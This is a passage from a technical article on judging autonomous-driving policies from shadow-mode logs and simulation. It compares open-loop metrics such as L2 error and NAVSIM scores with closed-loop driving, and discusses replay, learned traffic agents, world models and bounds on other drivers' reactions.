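Su argues that shadow mode needs a "god's eye view", some standard for deciding whether the driver or the software was right. Wang Haowei, an engineer Su quotes, suggested treating a large difference between their actions as a sign of driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, and a small one as a sign that the algorithm still has something to learn from the driver. But size is an unreliable guide. The difference is also large when the software overlooks a pedestrian and the driver brakes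 hard, and a difference of ten centimetres can be enough to scrape a parked van.

Sorting the disagreements also takes a lot of work. In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 10 million km with a policy in shadow mode and logs one disagreement per 10 km, which produces a million clips. Perhaps a thousand of them contain an error that could have hurt someone. At one minute per clip, reviewing them all takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people.

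A program could sort the clips first. If it kept 90% of the dangerous errors and wrongly kept 1% of everything else, reviewers would spend around 180 hours watching about 10,900 clips. They would find 900 dangerous errors and miss the other 100, which would be among the 989,000 clips that nobody watched.

The disagreement rate is also a poor measure of progress. In this example, fixing all thousand dangerous errors and changing nothing else would lower the rate by only 0.1%, while learning to coast like a thrifty driver might lower it by far more without preventing any injuries.

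### What agreement can hide

Agreement can be just as ambiguous. If the woman drives at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a policy trained on drivers like her may plan the same speed. The log then contains a perfect match and no trigger fires, although both the actual and planned speeds are over the limit.

Engineers could check the policy's plan against the traffic rules instead of the human's driving, but good drivers sometimes break those rules for a reason. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) therefore ignores a policy's violation if the human committed the same one in the same scene. The paper gives the example of a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around a stationary obstacle. This filter also removes apparent violations that come from labeling errors. However, it also ignores violations that a policy copies from a careless driver.

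Most agreement with the driver also comes from moments when any policy would agree. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues looked at three existing models that predict from real dashboard video whether the driver will accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78% to 83%, and on straight stretches all three scored about 90%. In turns, the weakest was right 32% of the time and the strongest 51%. An average over all driving hides most of that difference because people spend most of their time going straight.

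### Copying the driver's own motion

A silent policy usually receives the car's speed, acceleration and steering as well as camera images. In shadow mode, the human's driving produces these readings, so they reflect what she has just decided to do.

A policy could ignore its cameras and always plan for the car to keep doing what it is already doing. When the woman brakes for the van from 50 km/h at 3 m/s², she stops after about 4.6 seconds, during which the policy makes 46 decisions. It gets the first one wrong because the car isn't slowing down yet. It agrees with her on the other 45, or 98% of the total, because the car is already braking. If this policy were in control, it would hit the van because it would never start braking.

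*Causal confusion* is the general name for this fault, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the human's actions but doesn't cause them. De Haan and colleagues identified the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its typical result as low open-loop error but poor closed-loop performance. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a widespread form, the *copycat problem*, in which a policy that can see the recent past learns to repeat the previous action.

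Several remedies need more than a log. De Haan and colleagues' method trains a policy that can work with many different guesses about what causes what, then tests those guesses in the environment. They tried it only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Pfrommer and colleagues' method requires engineers to choose the state in which each demonstration starts, which is possible in a laboratory but not on a public road. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents*, however, learns from recordings alone, so the policy never acts during training.

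### A planner without cameras

In 2023 two research teams showed how well a policy could score by continuing the car's own motion. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of a thousand recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. In the usual test, a model plans the next three seconds. Its *L2 error* is the average distance between the points on its plan and the human driver's actual positions. A second measure counts how often the planned path would overlap another road user.

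In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that used no camera data. Its only inputs were 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, the most accurate camera-based model they tested it against. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% versus 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three plans out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

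The turn command made the test easier. Following common practice, the team derived it from the recording, setting the command to turn if the human's car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. Without the command, the network's error rose from 0.29 to 0.35 metres. Engineers face the same problem in shadow mode whenever the driver hasn't entered a destination. They can work out from the log where the driver turned, but giving the policy that information reveals part of the path it is supposed to predict.

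Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the car's past path also came from a human driver rather than the model. They removed it from the network's input, and the network still had an error of only 0.35 metres. When their planners also received the car's own motion, VAD had an error of 0.37 metres and UniAD, another well-known camera-based model, had an error of 0.46 metres. Going straight on at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data was straight driving, where continuing the current motion is usually good enough.

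They then changed VAD's inputs and found that its planning relied far more on the speed reading than on the camera images. When they replaced every image with a blank one, the model could no longer detect any objects, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

A different measure changed the ranking. Li and colleagues counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, which happened in 2.9% of the camera-free network's plans, 2.5% of VAD's and 1.6% of UniAD's. But this measure can be misleading too. When the team set VAD's speed reading to zero, its rate fell to 1.2%, because a car that hardly moves seldom reaches the edge of the road. UniAD's optional final step, which shifts its path away from other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the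 share of plans that crossed the edge from 1.7% to 7.8%.

The easy dataset was part of the problem. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving, tested five models, including Zhai and colleagues' network. That network had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst in closed loop. Open-loop error therefore identified the worst model once the scenes were hard enough, but its ranking of UniAD and VAD still did not match their closed-loop driving.

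Engineers can run similar checks on a policy in shadow mode. They can replay saved clips with blank images and see whether the agreement rate falls. They can also score only the moments when the driver starts a new action, such as the first half-second of braking, when the car's speed doesn't yet reflect her decision.

### Forty-five models in a simulated town

To find out whether a low error goes with good driving, researchers have to measure both for the same policy. Codevilla and colleagues did this in 2018 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained 45 models, varying the training data, the network and the training method. The models only steered, while an expert program with exact knowledge of the simulated town controlled the accelerator and brake.

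The team measured each model's steering error on recordings of the expert's driving, then let the model steer on 25 trips in a town and weather it hadn't encountered in training. Among the half of the models with the smallest errors, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was 0.39, ignoring the sign. Differences in error therefore accounted for only about 15% of the differences in success among those models.

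Two models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second model's steering signal contained a large, brief mistake in a bend, which hardly affected the average. In the town used for training, a model trained on 25 hours of driving had a slightly larger squared error than one trained on five hours, but it completed 76% of its trips, compared with 60%.

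The error predicted driving quality better when the recordings were better. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the team used drives in which they had disturbed the expert's steering and it had to recover. It reached 0.77 when they added images from two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These images look more like what a policy would see after drifting off the expert's course. A carmaker can't disturb its customers' steering to record recoveries, but many cars already have side cameras.

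The choice of measure also mattered. Codevilla and colleagues counted the moments when a model's steering differed from the expert's by more than a set fraction, so a one-degree error counts for more on a straight road than in a sharp bend. This raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.64 on the original recordings. They also compared models that differed in one design choice, such as network depth. The model with the lowest error was the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons under the new measure, and in 6 under squared error.

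The networks were small by today's standards, and the simulator looked like a video game. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak correlation to hold on real roads but were unsure whether the details would.

### When the closest match drove worst

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found an even worse result on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In nuPlan the planner receives an exact map and the true positions of all road users, so the test excludes perception errors. The open-loop score measures how closely the plan follows the human driver's path over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds and is graded on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop results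 below, the other vehicles follow simple rules and react to the tested car.

| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network using the route's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned, using possible routes through the lanes | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned, using outlines of the road and its users | 82 | 50 |
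| PlanCNN | Learned, using a picture-like map without the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that simulate 15 possible paths and choose the best | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |

The three planners that matched people best had the three lowest closed-loop scores. Across all six planners, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.77, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites.

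Dauner and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a scene in which IDM stayed safely on the road but lost most of its open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open's planned path followed the human's lane, but when it was in control, its small errors compounded until it left the road.

The copycat problem probably contributed. Adding the car's motion over the previous two seconds to the inputs of a basic version of PDM-Open raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Among the learned planners, PlanCNN drove best, and it doesn't receive the car's own motion.

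The team then built a hybrid that kept the first two seconds of each PDM-Closed plan and used a network to move the rest closer to what a human would do. The simulated car's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car made exactly the same movements as before and its closed-loop score stayed at 92. The open-loop score still doubled, from 42 to 84. Engineers who score silent plans can avoid this problem by judging only the part that the car would carry out before the policy replans.

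The closed-loop score has flaws too. PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 paths using a formula very similar to the benchmark's, which gives it an advantage over planners that don't. When the team replayed the human's recorded path in the same test, the replay scored only 80, partly because the controller sometimes drifted from the path. PDM-Closed's score of 92 therefore doesn't show that it drives better than a person, and it can't change lanes. But these flaws can't explain the hybrid's result, which depends only on the open-loop score.

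### Scoring safety and progress

Later work has mostly confirmed that distance from the human's path is a bad measure. What changed after 2023 was the alternative. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a score that simulates the policy's plan for four seconds among the recorded traffic and checks what happens:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5·*TTC* + 2·*C* + 5·*EP*) / 12

*NC* falls below 1 if the car causes a collision, and *DAC* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. *TTC* is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, *C* is 1 if the ride is comfortable, and *EP* measures progress from 0 to 1.

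If the policy passes the van safely and comfortably and makes 80% of the possible progress, its score is (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. The same plan would fail on L2 error because it ends many metres from where the woman stopped. If the plan hits the oncoming car, the score is 0. The test is still open loop, because the policy makes one plan and receives no observations of what follows.

Cao and colleagues tested a revised version of the score on 83 nuPlan planners. Distance from the human's path and nuPlan's own open-loop score both had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The revised score, with one plan per scene, had a correlation of 0.83, which means it accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores. When the team also scored plans that started from invented positions near the human's path, the correlation rose to 0.89, or about 80% of the variation.

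The 83 planners ranged from programs that keep the car's speed constant to variants of PDM-Closed. Such large differences in quality make a high correlation more likely, although the relationship was also strong among the 46 learned planners. All of them received the true positions of other road users, so the result doesn't cover policies that interpret camera images.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch collected published results for models that other researchers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with other vehicles that react. Bench2Drive's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

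| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with the driving score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| L2 error | −0.36 (−1 would be ideal) | 7 |
| Full NAVSIM score | 0.90 | 8 |
| Progress alone | 0.83 | 8 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 | 8 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 8 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 | 8 |

The result for L2 error could easily be due to chance. The result for the full score probably isn't, but it is imprecise because it comes from only eight models. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 0.5 to 0.98. The models also differed in their networks, sensors and training data. Driving scores vary by around five points when researchers repeat the same test, and most of the published figures come from a single run.

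Avoiding collisions predicted the driving score poorly. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure, so it barely separated them. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it came third on the full NAVSIM score but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. A slightly slow car loses very little in four seconds of simulation, but over a whole route it may miss a green light and fall further behind while waiting for the next one.

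The strength of the correlation depends partly on how Bench2Drive scores driving. A benchmark that penalised slowness less and collisions more might favour SafeDrive. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) discusses flaws in Bench2Drive's protocol and notes that models can learn to steer towards the navigation points they receive, so a high score may partly reflect that shortcut.

### Weaker evidence for the strongest policies

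In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the NAVSIM score separated weak models from strong ones but ranked the strongest models less well. The three models with the highest NAVSIM scores, between 91.6 and 93.5, had driving scores of 67, 89 and 83. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts openpilot for closed-loop driving, also reports that models close to human level on NAVSIM-style tests may still drive much worse in closed loop. The test may not be precise enough to measure small differences near the top of its scale.

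Developers have also begun to train policies on these scores. According to *LaWanle* (2026), some use them as rewards and others train the planner to predict them. A score that predicted good driving may stop doing so once policies are trained on it, because a policy can learn to exploit gaps in the score. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which training on open-loop rewards could reduce safety margins in exchange for faster progress.

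The reverse can also happen. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two versions of the ReCogDrive model, one given additional open-loop training and the other additional closed-loop training. On the open-loop test, 77% of the open-loop version's plans were collision-free, compared with 53% of the closed-loop version's. The closed-loop training had focused on one point of each plan, while the test scored the whole plan. As with Dauner and colleagues' hybrid, much of the score came from parts of the plan that the training for actual driving had not focused on.

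Counting only collisions can be misleading. In the same paper, the original version of another model, LAW, had a perfect collision-free rate on the recorded scenes because it planned to stand almost still.

A plan can also score well but be hard for the car to follow. Most models output a series of points and are trained to place each point near the human's path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that this training doesn't guarantee a physically plausible path between the points, so the controller may struggle to follow it. In shadow mode, engineers can check for this by running each plan through a model of the car's steering and brakes.

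The 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats open-loop scores as supplementary indicators. Similarly, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, another 2026 survey, recommends combining a score from real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

In shadow mode, engineers usually have to rely on what the customer's car detected with its own software to judge whether a plan was safe. If the software missed a cyclist, a plan that drives through the cyclist gets a perfect safety score. Labels made in hindsight from the whole clip would catch some of these cases, but the car has to upload the clip. Benchmarks such as nuPlan largely avoid this problem because the simulator has the position of every recorded road user.

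Silent scores are probably most useful for comparing successive versions of one policy. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell in a regular way as training data and computing power increased. The relationship did not hold across different kinds of model. A carmaker that trains the same network on more data can therefore trust a lower open-loop error more than one that has switched to a new design.

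All of these correlation studies measured driving quality in a simulator. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues called for a similar study with physical vehicles on real roads. A carmaker that had run several versions of its driving policy in shadow mode before releasing them would have the data for such a study. It could compare each version's shadow-mode score with its driving record after release.

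## Can simulation supply the missing responses?

Simulation can continue a log past the moment when the policy would have acted differently, but engineers have to decide how the other road users respond. This choice makes little difference for the first second or two, but over a whole manoeuvre it can determine whether the simulated car crashes. The available checks mostly compare simulated drivers with recorded traffic, in which people were reacting to other drivers rather than to the policy.

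The methods differ mainly in what they assume about everybody else.

| Method | What other road users do once the policy departs from the log |
|---|---|
| Virtual vehicle running in the car | Carry on as the real car's sensors record them, for a few seconds |
| Log replay | Repeat their recorded movements |
| Replay with a switch | Repeat their recorded movements until the policy departs too far, then follow a behaviour model |
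| Learned reactive agents | Keep to their recorded routes, but steer, brake and accelerate in response |
| Learned world model | Move however the image-generating network makes them move |

### A virtual car that drives alongside the real one

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), the method behind the silent testing described earlier. In *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), Wachenfeld argued that nobody could afford enough road driving to prove an automated car's safety statistically before large numbers of people used it. He discussed VAAFO as a way to collect some of the missing data.

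Because the virtual car can drift away from the real one, Wang converted the position of every detected object, as described earlier. A full conversion also accounts for a difference in heading. If **p** is the object's position measured from the real car, **d** the virtual car's displacement and φ the difference in heading, the converted position is:

**p′** = *R*(−φ) · (**p** − **d**)

where *R* is a rotation. The heading matters more the further away the object is. If the virtual car has turned 5 degrees to the left, a lorry 40 metres straight ahead of the real car is about 3.5 metres to the right of the virtual car's centre line, roughly the width of a lane.

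A policy that takes camera images directly can't use this conversion, which works only on a list of detected objects.

The computing power the method needs depends on how long each virtual car lasts and how often a new one starts. If each lasts 3 seconds and a new one starts every half second, six run at once, each needing its own copy of the policy. That is a heavy load for a computer that also runs the live software. If each lasts 2 seconds and a new one starts every 5 seconds, one copy is enough, but for 60% of the drive no virtual car is running.

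*A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes how VAAFO then filters the results. The first module compares the virtual car's intended path with the human's and passes on cases where they differ by more than a set distance. The second tries to correct the recorded view of the surroundings, since the policy may have swerved for an object that wasn't there. The third measures how dangerous the remaining cases were, and the fourth saves the worst. Wang developed his own danger index for this. A simpler measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has four seconds left.

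The third module is the weak point because other road users react to the real car, not the virtual one. A driver who would have braked for the virtual car instead drives straight through it. Weber and colleagues describe a case in which the software perceives the scene correctly and behaves acceptably, but the method classifies its behaviour as dangerous because another road user doesn't respond to the virtual car. People have to remove such cases by hand.

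They also point out that the saved scenes depend on one car's sensors and one version of the software. A new version may have trouble in situations that the old one handled well, so the car saved no scenes from them. At the time, they knew of no implementation for city traffic.

The published demonstrations are small. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) illustrated the method with two simulated cases and one real one in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, and reported that its triggers found critical situations. Three cases can show that the method runs but are too few to measure how often its verdicts are right. In his thesis, Wang used simulations and road tests to examine the method's coverage and where it stops applying. He treats it as one of several validation methods, which seems right because it holds only while the virtual car stays close to the real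 one.

### Log replay and the drivers who never react

Log replay, which runs on a server after the drive, also assumes that other road users don't react to what the tested policy does. Suo, Wong and colleagues (2023) wrote in *MIXSIM* that the self-driving industry largely relied on this kind of replay, and argued that it limits how realistic the tests are and how far engineers can interpret them.

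The emergency-braking evaluator that Wang and colleagues built at Li Auto, described earlier, is a cautious use of simulation. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, but the car departs from the recording only after the system brakes, so the result needs fewer assumptions than a simulation of the whole drive.

Li Auto's test still needs some responses from other drivers. In the harmless scenarios, the score falls by the percentage of speed the car loses to needless braking. A drop from 60 to 45 km/h lowers the score by 25 points whether the road behind is empty or a lorry is ten metres away, although a rear-end collision is the main reason to worry about needless braking. Adding a replayed lorry wouldn't help much because, like the recorded follower on the motorway, it would never brake.

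Replay can make the policy look better than it is as well as worse, so engineers can't treat a pass as reliable. Suppose the woman indicates early on a slip road, and a driver on the motorway slows down to let her in. The policy would have indicated late, but in the replay the driver slows down anyway. The policy then merges into a gap that the woman's indicator created, and this scores the same as a well-judged merge.

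Wang and colleagues found that Li Auto's learned system beat the older rules in replay simulation and later, in customers' cars, on distance driven per accident. The ranking was therefore the same in simulation and on the road, but with only one pair of systems, that could easily happen by luck. A 20-point rise in the simulated score also doesn't translate into any particular reduction in accidents.

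### Switching from the recording to a model

Weber and colleagues proposed *adaptive replay-to-sim*, a method that uses the recording for as long as it is valid. The tested software replaces one vehicle in a recorded scene, and a monitoring program compares the software's path with the original human driver's. While the two are similar, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Once the difference exceeds a threshold, behaviour models control the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

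If the threshold is 10 centimetres, the models take over almost immediately and the scene soon has little in common with the recording. If it is 5 metres, the other drivers ignore a car that has already moved into their lane. The right value probably depends on the scene, because half a metre matters much more beside a cyclist than on an empty road.

They planned to use drone recordings, which show everyone in the area, including people hidden from the car. The recordings also show where each driver came from and went, so engineers can give the simulated drivers sensible destinations. They include the time before the policy departed from the recording, so engineers can rewind the scene, make the surrounding traffic more aggressive and run it again. If the policy's plan was safe with patient drivers but caused a crash with slightly impatient ones, engineers learn something about why it was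 risky.

A drone doesn't record what the car's own sensors would have detected, so engineers have to simulate that too, and lose some of the realism that made shadow mode attractive. Weber and colleagues suggest recording the same scenes from the car and from above, in traffic or on a proving ground, to check one against the other. They also say that the validity of the behaviour models is crucial, but their proposal only defines when a model takes over and doesn't establish whether it behaves like a person.

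### How closely simulated drivers match real ones

MixSim, a system from Suo and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, is an attempt to build such a model from recorded traffic. It separates where a driver is going from how the driver gets there.

The program first infers each driver's route by finding the sequence of lane segments that best explains the recorded positions. A neural network then takes the map, the routes and everyone's recent movements, and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle for each vehicle. This method assumes that a driver who took the second exit would still take it if the tested car had behaved differently, but might brake on the way. That is reasonable for most traffic, but it fails when the tested car makes another driver change route, for example by blocking the lane so that the driver behind turns off.

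During training, the network controlled the simulated vehicles for several seconds at a time and learned to reduce their distance from the recorded positions. This taught it to correct its own drift, which ordinary behaviour cloning often fails to teach.

Suo and colleagues compared the simulated vehicles with real ones in 2,500 recorded urban scenes. The models received five seconds of history and simulated the next six.

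| Simulated drivers | Error in final position | Error along the road | Error across the road | Vehicles that collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, on the recorded path | 12.5 m | 11.9 m | 1.4 m | 2.0% |
| Learned, without the recorded route | 5.8 m | 5.3 m | 1.3 m | 1.2% |
| MixSim | 5.0 m | 4.9 m | 0.7 m | 1.1% |
| Plain replay | 0 by definition | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

This directly measures how far simulated drivers end up from real ones, though MixSim's developers made the measurement themselves. MixSim was clearly better than the simple rules that control the other cars in many simulators. Compared with the learned model without routes, MixSim's use of routes nearly halved the error across the road but reduced the error along it by less than a tenth. The collisions in plain replay probably come from errors in the recorded outlines.

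The remaining error is about one car length in how far along the road a vehicle has travelled, which reflects when its driver braked or accelerated. Engineers need that timing to judge whether a driver would have yielded. The speed and acceleration distributions also point to errors in braking and accelerating. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, MixSim scored 0.04 for speed and 0.33 for acceleration, and the simple rules on the recorded path also scored 0.33 for acceleration. Noise in the recorded positions could account for part of the acceleration mismatch, because small position errors become large acceleration errors.

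Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same driver might brake a second earlier on a different morning. No model could predict every car's position, but a model can still be useful if it gets the range of behaviour right. Engineers then have to run each scene many times, and the result is a probability of a crash.

A larger limitation is that the five-metre figure applies only to recorded traffic. Nobody can calculate the same error for a scene in which the policy did something else, because there is no recording to compare it with. Suo and colleagues also varied the tested vehicle's behaviour, and in those tests they counted collisions, of which MixSim had the fewest. Fewer collisions usually mean that the simulated drivers are reacting, but not necessarily that they are realistic. Real drivers sometimes look at their phones, and a simulation in which they always brake in time would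 make a reckless policy look safe.

MixSim can also search for dangerous situations. A search program tries different routes for one of the other vehicles and keeps those that bring that vehicle closest to hitting the tested car, while the rest of the traffic continues to react. This finds weaknesses faster than waiting for them to appear, but it doesn't show how often they would occur.

### Four-second simulations and invented viewpoints

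NAVSIM avoids most of the problem by simulating only four seconds. It assumes that other road users don't respond to the tested car during that time, and it doesn't let the policy revise its plan. A policy with a poor first plan therefore fails, even if it would have corrected that plan half a second later. A policy that would have drifted further off course with each new plan may pass.

Pseudo-simulation, a method from Cao and colleagues, partly makes up for the missing replanning. Before the test, a program reconstructs the scene from the recording and generates camera images from nearby positions, with the car further to one side, further ahead or turned slightly. The policy plans first from the car's real position and then from the nearby ones. The nearby positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car count most towards the score.

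This lets engineers test whether a policy would steer back after the 79-centimetre drift in the earlier example. They can prepare the images once and use them for every policy. Generated images have faults, particularly where the original cameras never had a clear view, so engineers need to check that a policy isn't reacting to a smear in the image.

Cao and colleagues found a higher correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop scores when they used the invented positions. Those scores also come from simulation, so the correlation measures how well a simulation that needs less compute agrees with one that needs more. If nuPlan's simulated drivers yield too readily, a method that predicts nuPlan's results perfectly will have the same error.

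### World models that generate the next images

A *world model*, such as the evaluation network that Elluswamy presented for Tesla, generates the next camera images from recent ones and the policy's actions. The policy can drive inside the generated video, and engineers don't need a list of detected objects or a separate program for each driver.

The image generator now determines how the other drivers behave, which makes their behaviour harder to inspect. An engineer using MixSim can look up the oncoming car's route and acceleration, but in generated video she can see only that it slowed down. If the car disappears behind a van and never reappears, the policy passes safely through an empty lane and the test records a success.

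Engineers can check such a model by giving it the actions that a human took and comparing the images it generates with the recorded ones. As with MixSim, this check does not test whether the model correctly predicts what the policy's actions would have caused.

The model's errors are also likely to make a policy's actions look more reasonable than they are. People rarely pull out around a parked van unless they judge the gap to be large enough, so in recordings the oncoming car is usually far away or gives way. A network trained on these recordings may learn that pulling out makes oncoming cars give way. When a policy then pulls out recklessly, the model could generate a driver who gives way even though a real driver would not have. Similarly, people usually brake for a reason, so a model might respond to needless braking by generating brake lights ahead.

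This is the same problem as in the amber-light example, and more recordings of careful driving don't remove it. Footage of someone taking the action for a reason unrelated to the traffic, or of the policy taking it wrongly, would help. Unlike ordinary shadow mode, supervised test drives produce some of this footage.

### When the safety driver takes over

Waymo has used simulation to estimate what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over from its software. This is the reverse of the shadow-mode question, in which the human does the driving and the policy's whole drive is missing. After a takeover, simulation has to supply only the last few seconds of the policy's drive.

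Suppose the software is approaching a crossing at 40 km/h when the safety driver brakes because a pedestrian is close to the kerb. Engineers restart the software in simulation from the moment before she touched the pedal. The simulated car might brake three tenths of a second later than she did and still stop in time, so her intervention was unnecessary. Or it might hit the pedestrian, in which case the company has found a dangerous failure without anyone being hurt.

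A takeover is a better starting point for simulation than a shadow log, because until then the drivers and pedestrians nearby were responding to the software's own driving, and the software had driven the car to its position. The simulation also has to cover only a short period. But somebody still has to decide whether a pedestrian would have stepped back. The takeovers also include only situations that worried the safety driver, so they leave out any danger that she didn't notice and that led to nothing.

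A company that later removes its safety drivers can check these simulations against the software's actual collisions, which a company with only shadow logs can't do. If 1,000 takeovers in 5 million kilometres produced 10 simulated collisions, and there were no other collisions, then the same software without a safety driver should have about 10 collisions in the next 5 million kilometres on similar roads. A count of 30 would mean that the simulated pedestrians had avoided the car too easily, or that the safety drivers had prevented collisions in ways that nobody logged. One difficulty is that the company has usually changed the software by then.

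### The circularity objection

All of these methods use human driving to learn or check how people react. A sceptic can object that this is circular. Engineers run simulations because they don't know how people would respond to the policy, but they need that same information to check the simulated responses, and they can collect it only by letting the policy act.

Put more exactly, recordings show how likely a reaction is when a human took an action in a given situation:

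P(reaction | situation, human's action)

The simulation needs

P(reaction | situation, policy's action)

The two are equal if other people respond only to how the car moves, human drivers have made the same movement in similar situations, and the log contains their reasons for making it.

Those conditions often hold. A follower can't tell whether a person or a program pressed the brake, and recordings contain millions of examples of moderate braking. A model of followers trained on them should work tolerably well for a policy that brakes like a person. The objection is much stronger when the policy does something that people don't do, such as creeping forward at a junction in steps of 20 centimetres. The model then has to extrapolate, and its score on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how well it does so. The objection is also stronger when people can recognise an automated car. A pedestrian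 who believes that the car will always stop may step out in front of it, and recordings of human driving contain no examples of people acting on that belief.

I think the objection is right that only data from the policy acting can settle whether the simulated reactions are correct, but that simulation can still be useful before that data exists. The data can also go out of date. Wachenfeld notes that a proof of safety from past driving is strictly valid only for the past, because traffic keeps changing, and people's habits around automated cars will presumably change too.

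### Short horizons and bounded reactions

Engineers can reduce their dependence on a reaction model by asking about less time. Other people need a moment to notice what the car has done. If a driver needs *r* seconds to react and then brakes at *b*, the distance between where he really ends up and where a replay puts him after *t* seconds is at most

½ · *b* · (*t* − *r*)²

provided he hasn't stopped by then. With a reaction time of one second and hard braking at 6 m/s², replay can be wrong by 3 metres after two seconds and by 27 metres after four. For gentle braking at 2 m/s², the figures are 1 metre and 9 metres. A two-second replay of an emergency brake is therefore fairly safe to interpret. Four seconds, the length of a NAVSIM simulation, is long enough for a reaction to change the result on a fast road.

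But many bad decisions take longer than two seconds to cause harm. For those, engineers can test a range of assumed reactions instead of one, from the least to the most helpful they consider plausible, and see whether the conclusion changes.

Suppose that, on the street with the delivery van, the policy would drive 25 metres in the oncoming lane at 20 km/h to pass the van, which takes 4.5 seconds. The oncoming car is travelling at 30 km/h. The outcome depends on how far that car is from the point where the policy's car would return to its own lane.

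| Oncoming car's distance from that point | Unhelpful driver | Helpful driver | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Speeds up at 1 m/s² and covers 48 m in the time | Slows down | Safe either way |
| 30 m | Keeps his speed and arrives after 3.6 s | Reacts after 1 s, brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 20 m | Depends on the driver |
| 10 m | Keeps his speed | Reacts after 1 s, brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 13 m to stop | Unsafe either way |

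Only the middle row needs a model of the driver. If a fleet logs 1,000 such plans, of which 900 are safe either way, 20 are unsafe either way and 80 depend on the driver, then between 2% and 10% of the plans would have ended badly if the car had carried them out unchanged. Calculating this range requires no assumption about how patient people are.

The width of that range shows how much of the result rests on assumptions, and more logs of the same kind won't narrow it. The bounds also hold only if other drivers stay within the limits the engineers chose. An oncoming driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² would make the first row unsafe, but if engineers allow for every conceivable reaction, almost no manoeuvre on a two-lane road passes. Recorded traffic is a reasonable guide for setting the limits, although it has the same gaps as before.

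This method works best for manoeuvres with one decision and one important reaction. In longer interactions, such as two drivers negotiating a merge, each reaction leads to another, and after a few exchanges the best and worst cases are so far apart that the range between them contains every outcome.

### A real vehicle among simulated traffic

A mixed-reality test puts a real vehicle on a closed track and surrounds it with simulated traffic. The policy controls the vehicle, so the tyres, brakes and steering respond as they would on the road, but hitting a simulated lorry causes no damage. Using a real vehicle removes the errors that come from modelling one, such as the speed drift that Karle and colleagues measured between their van and its digital twin.

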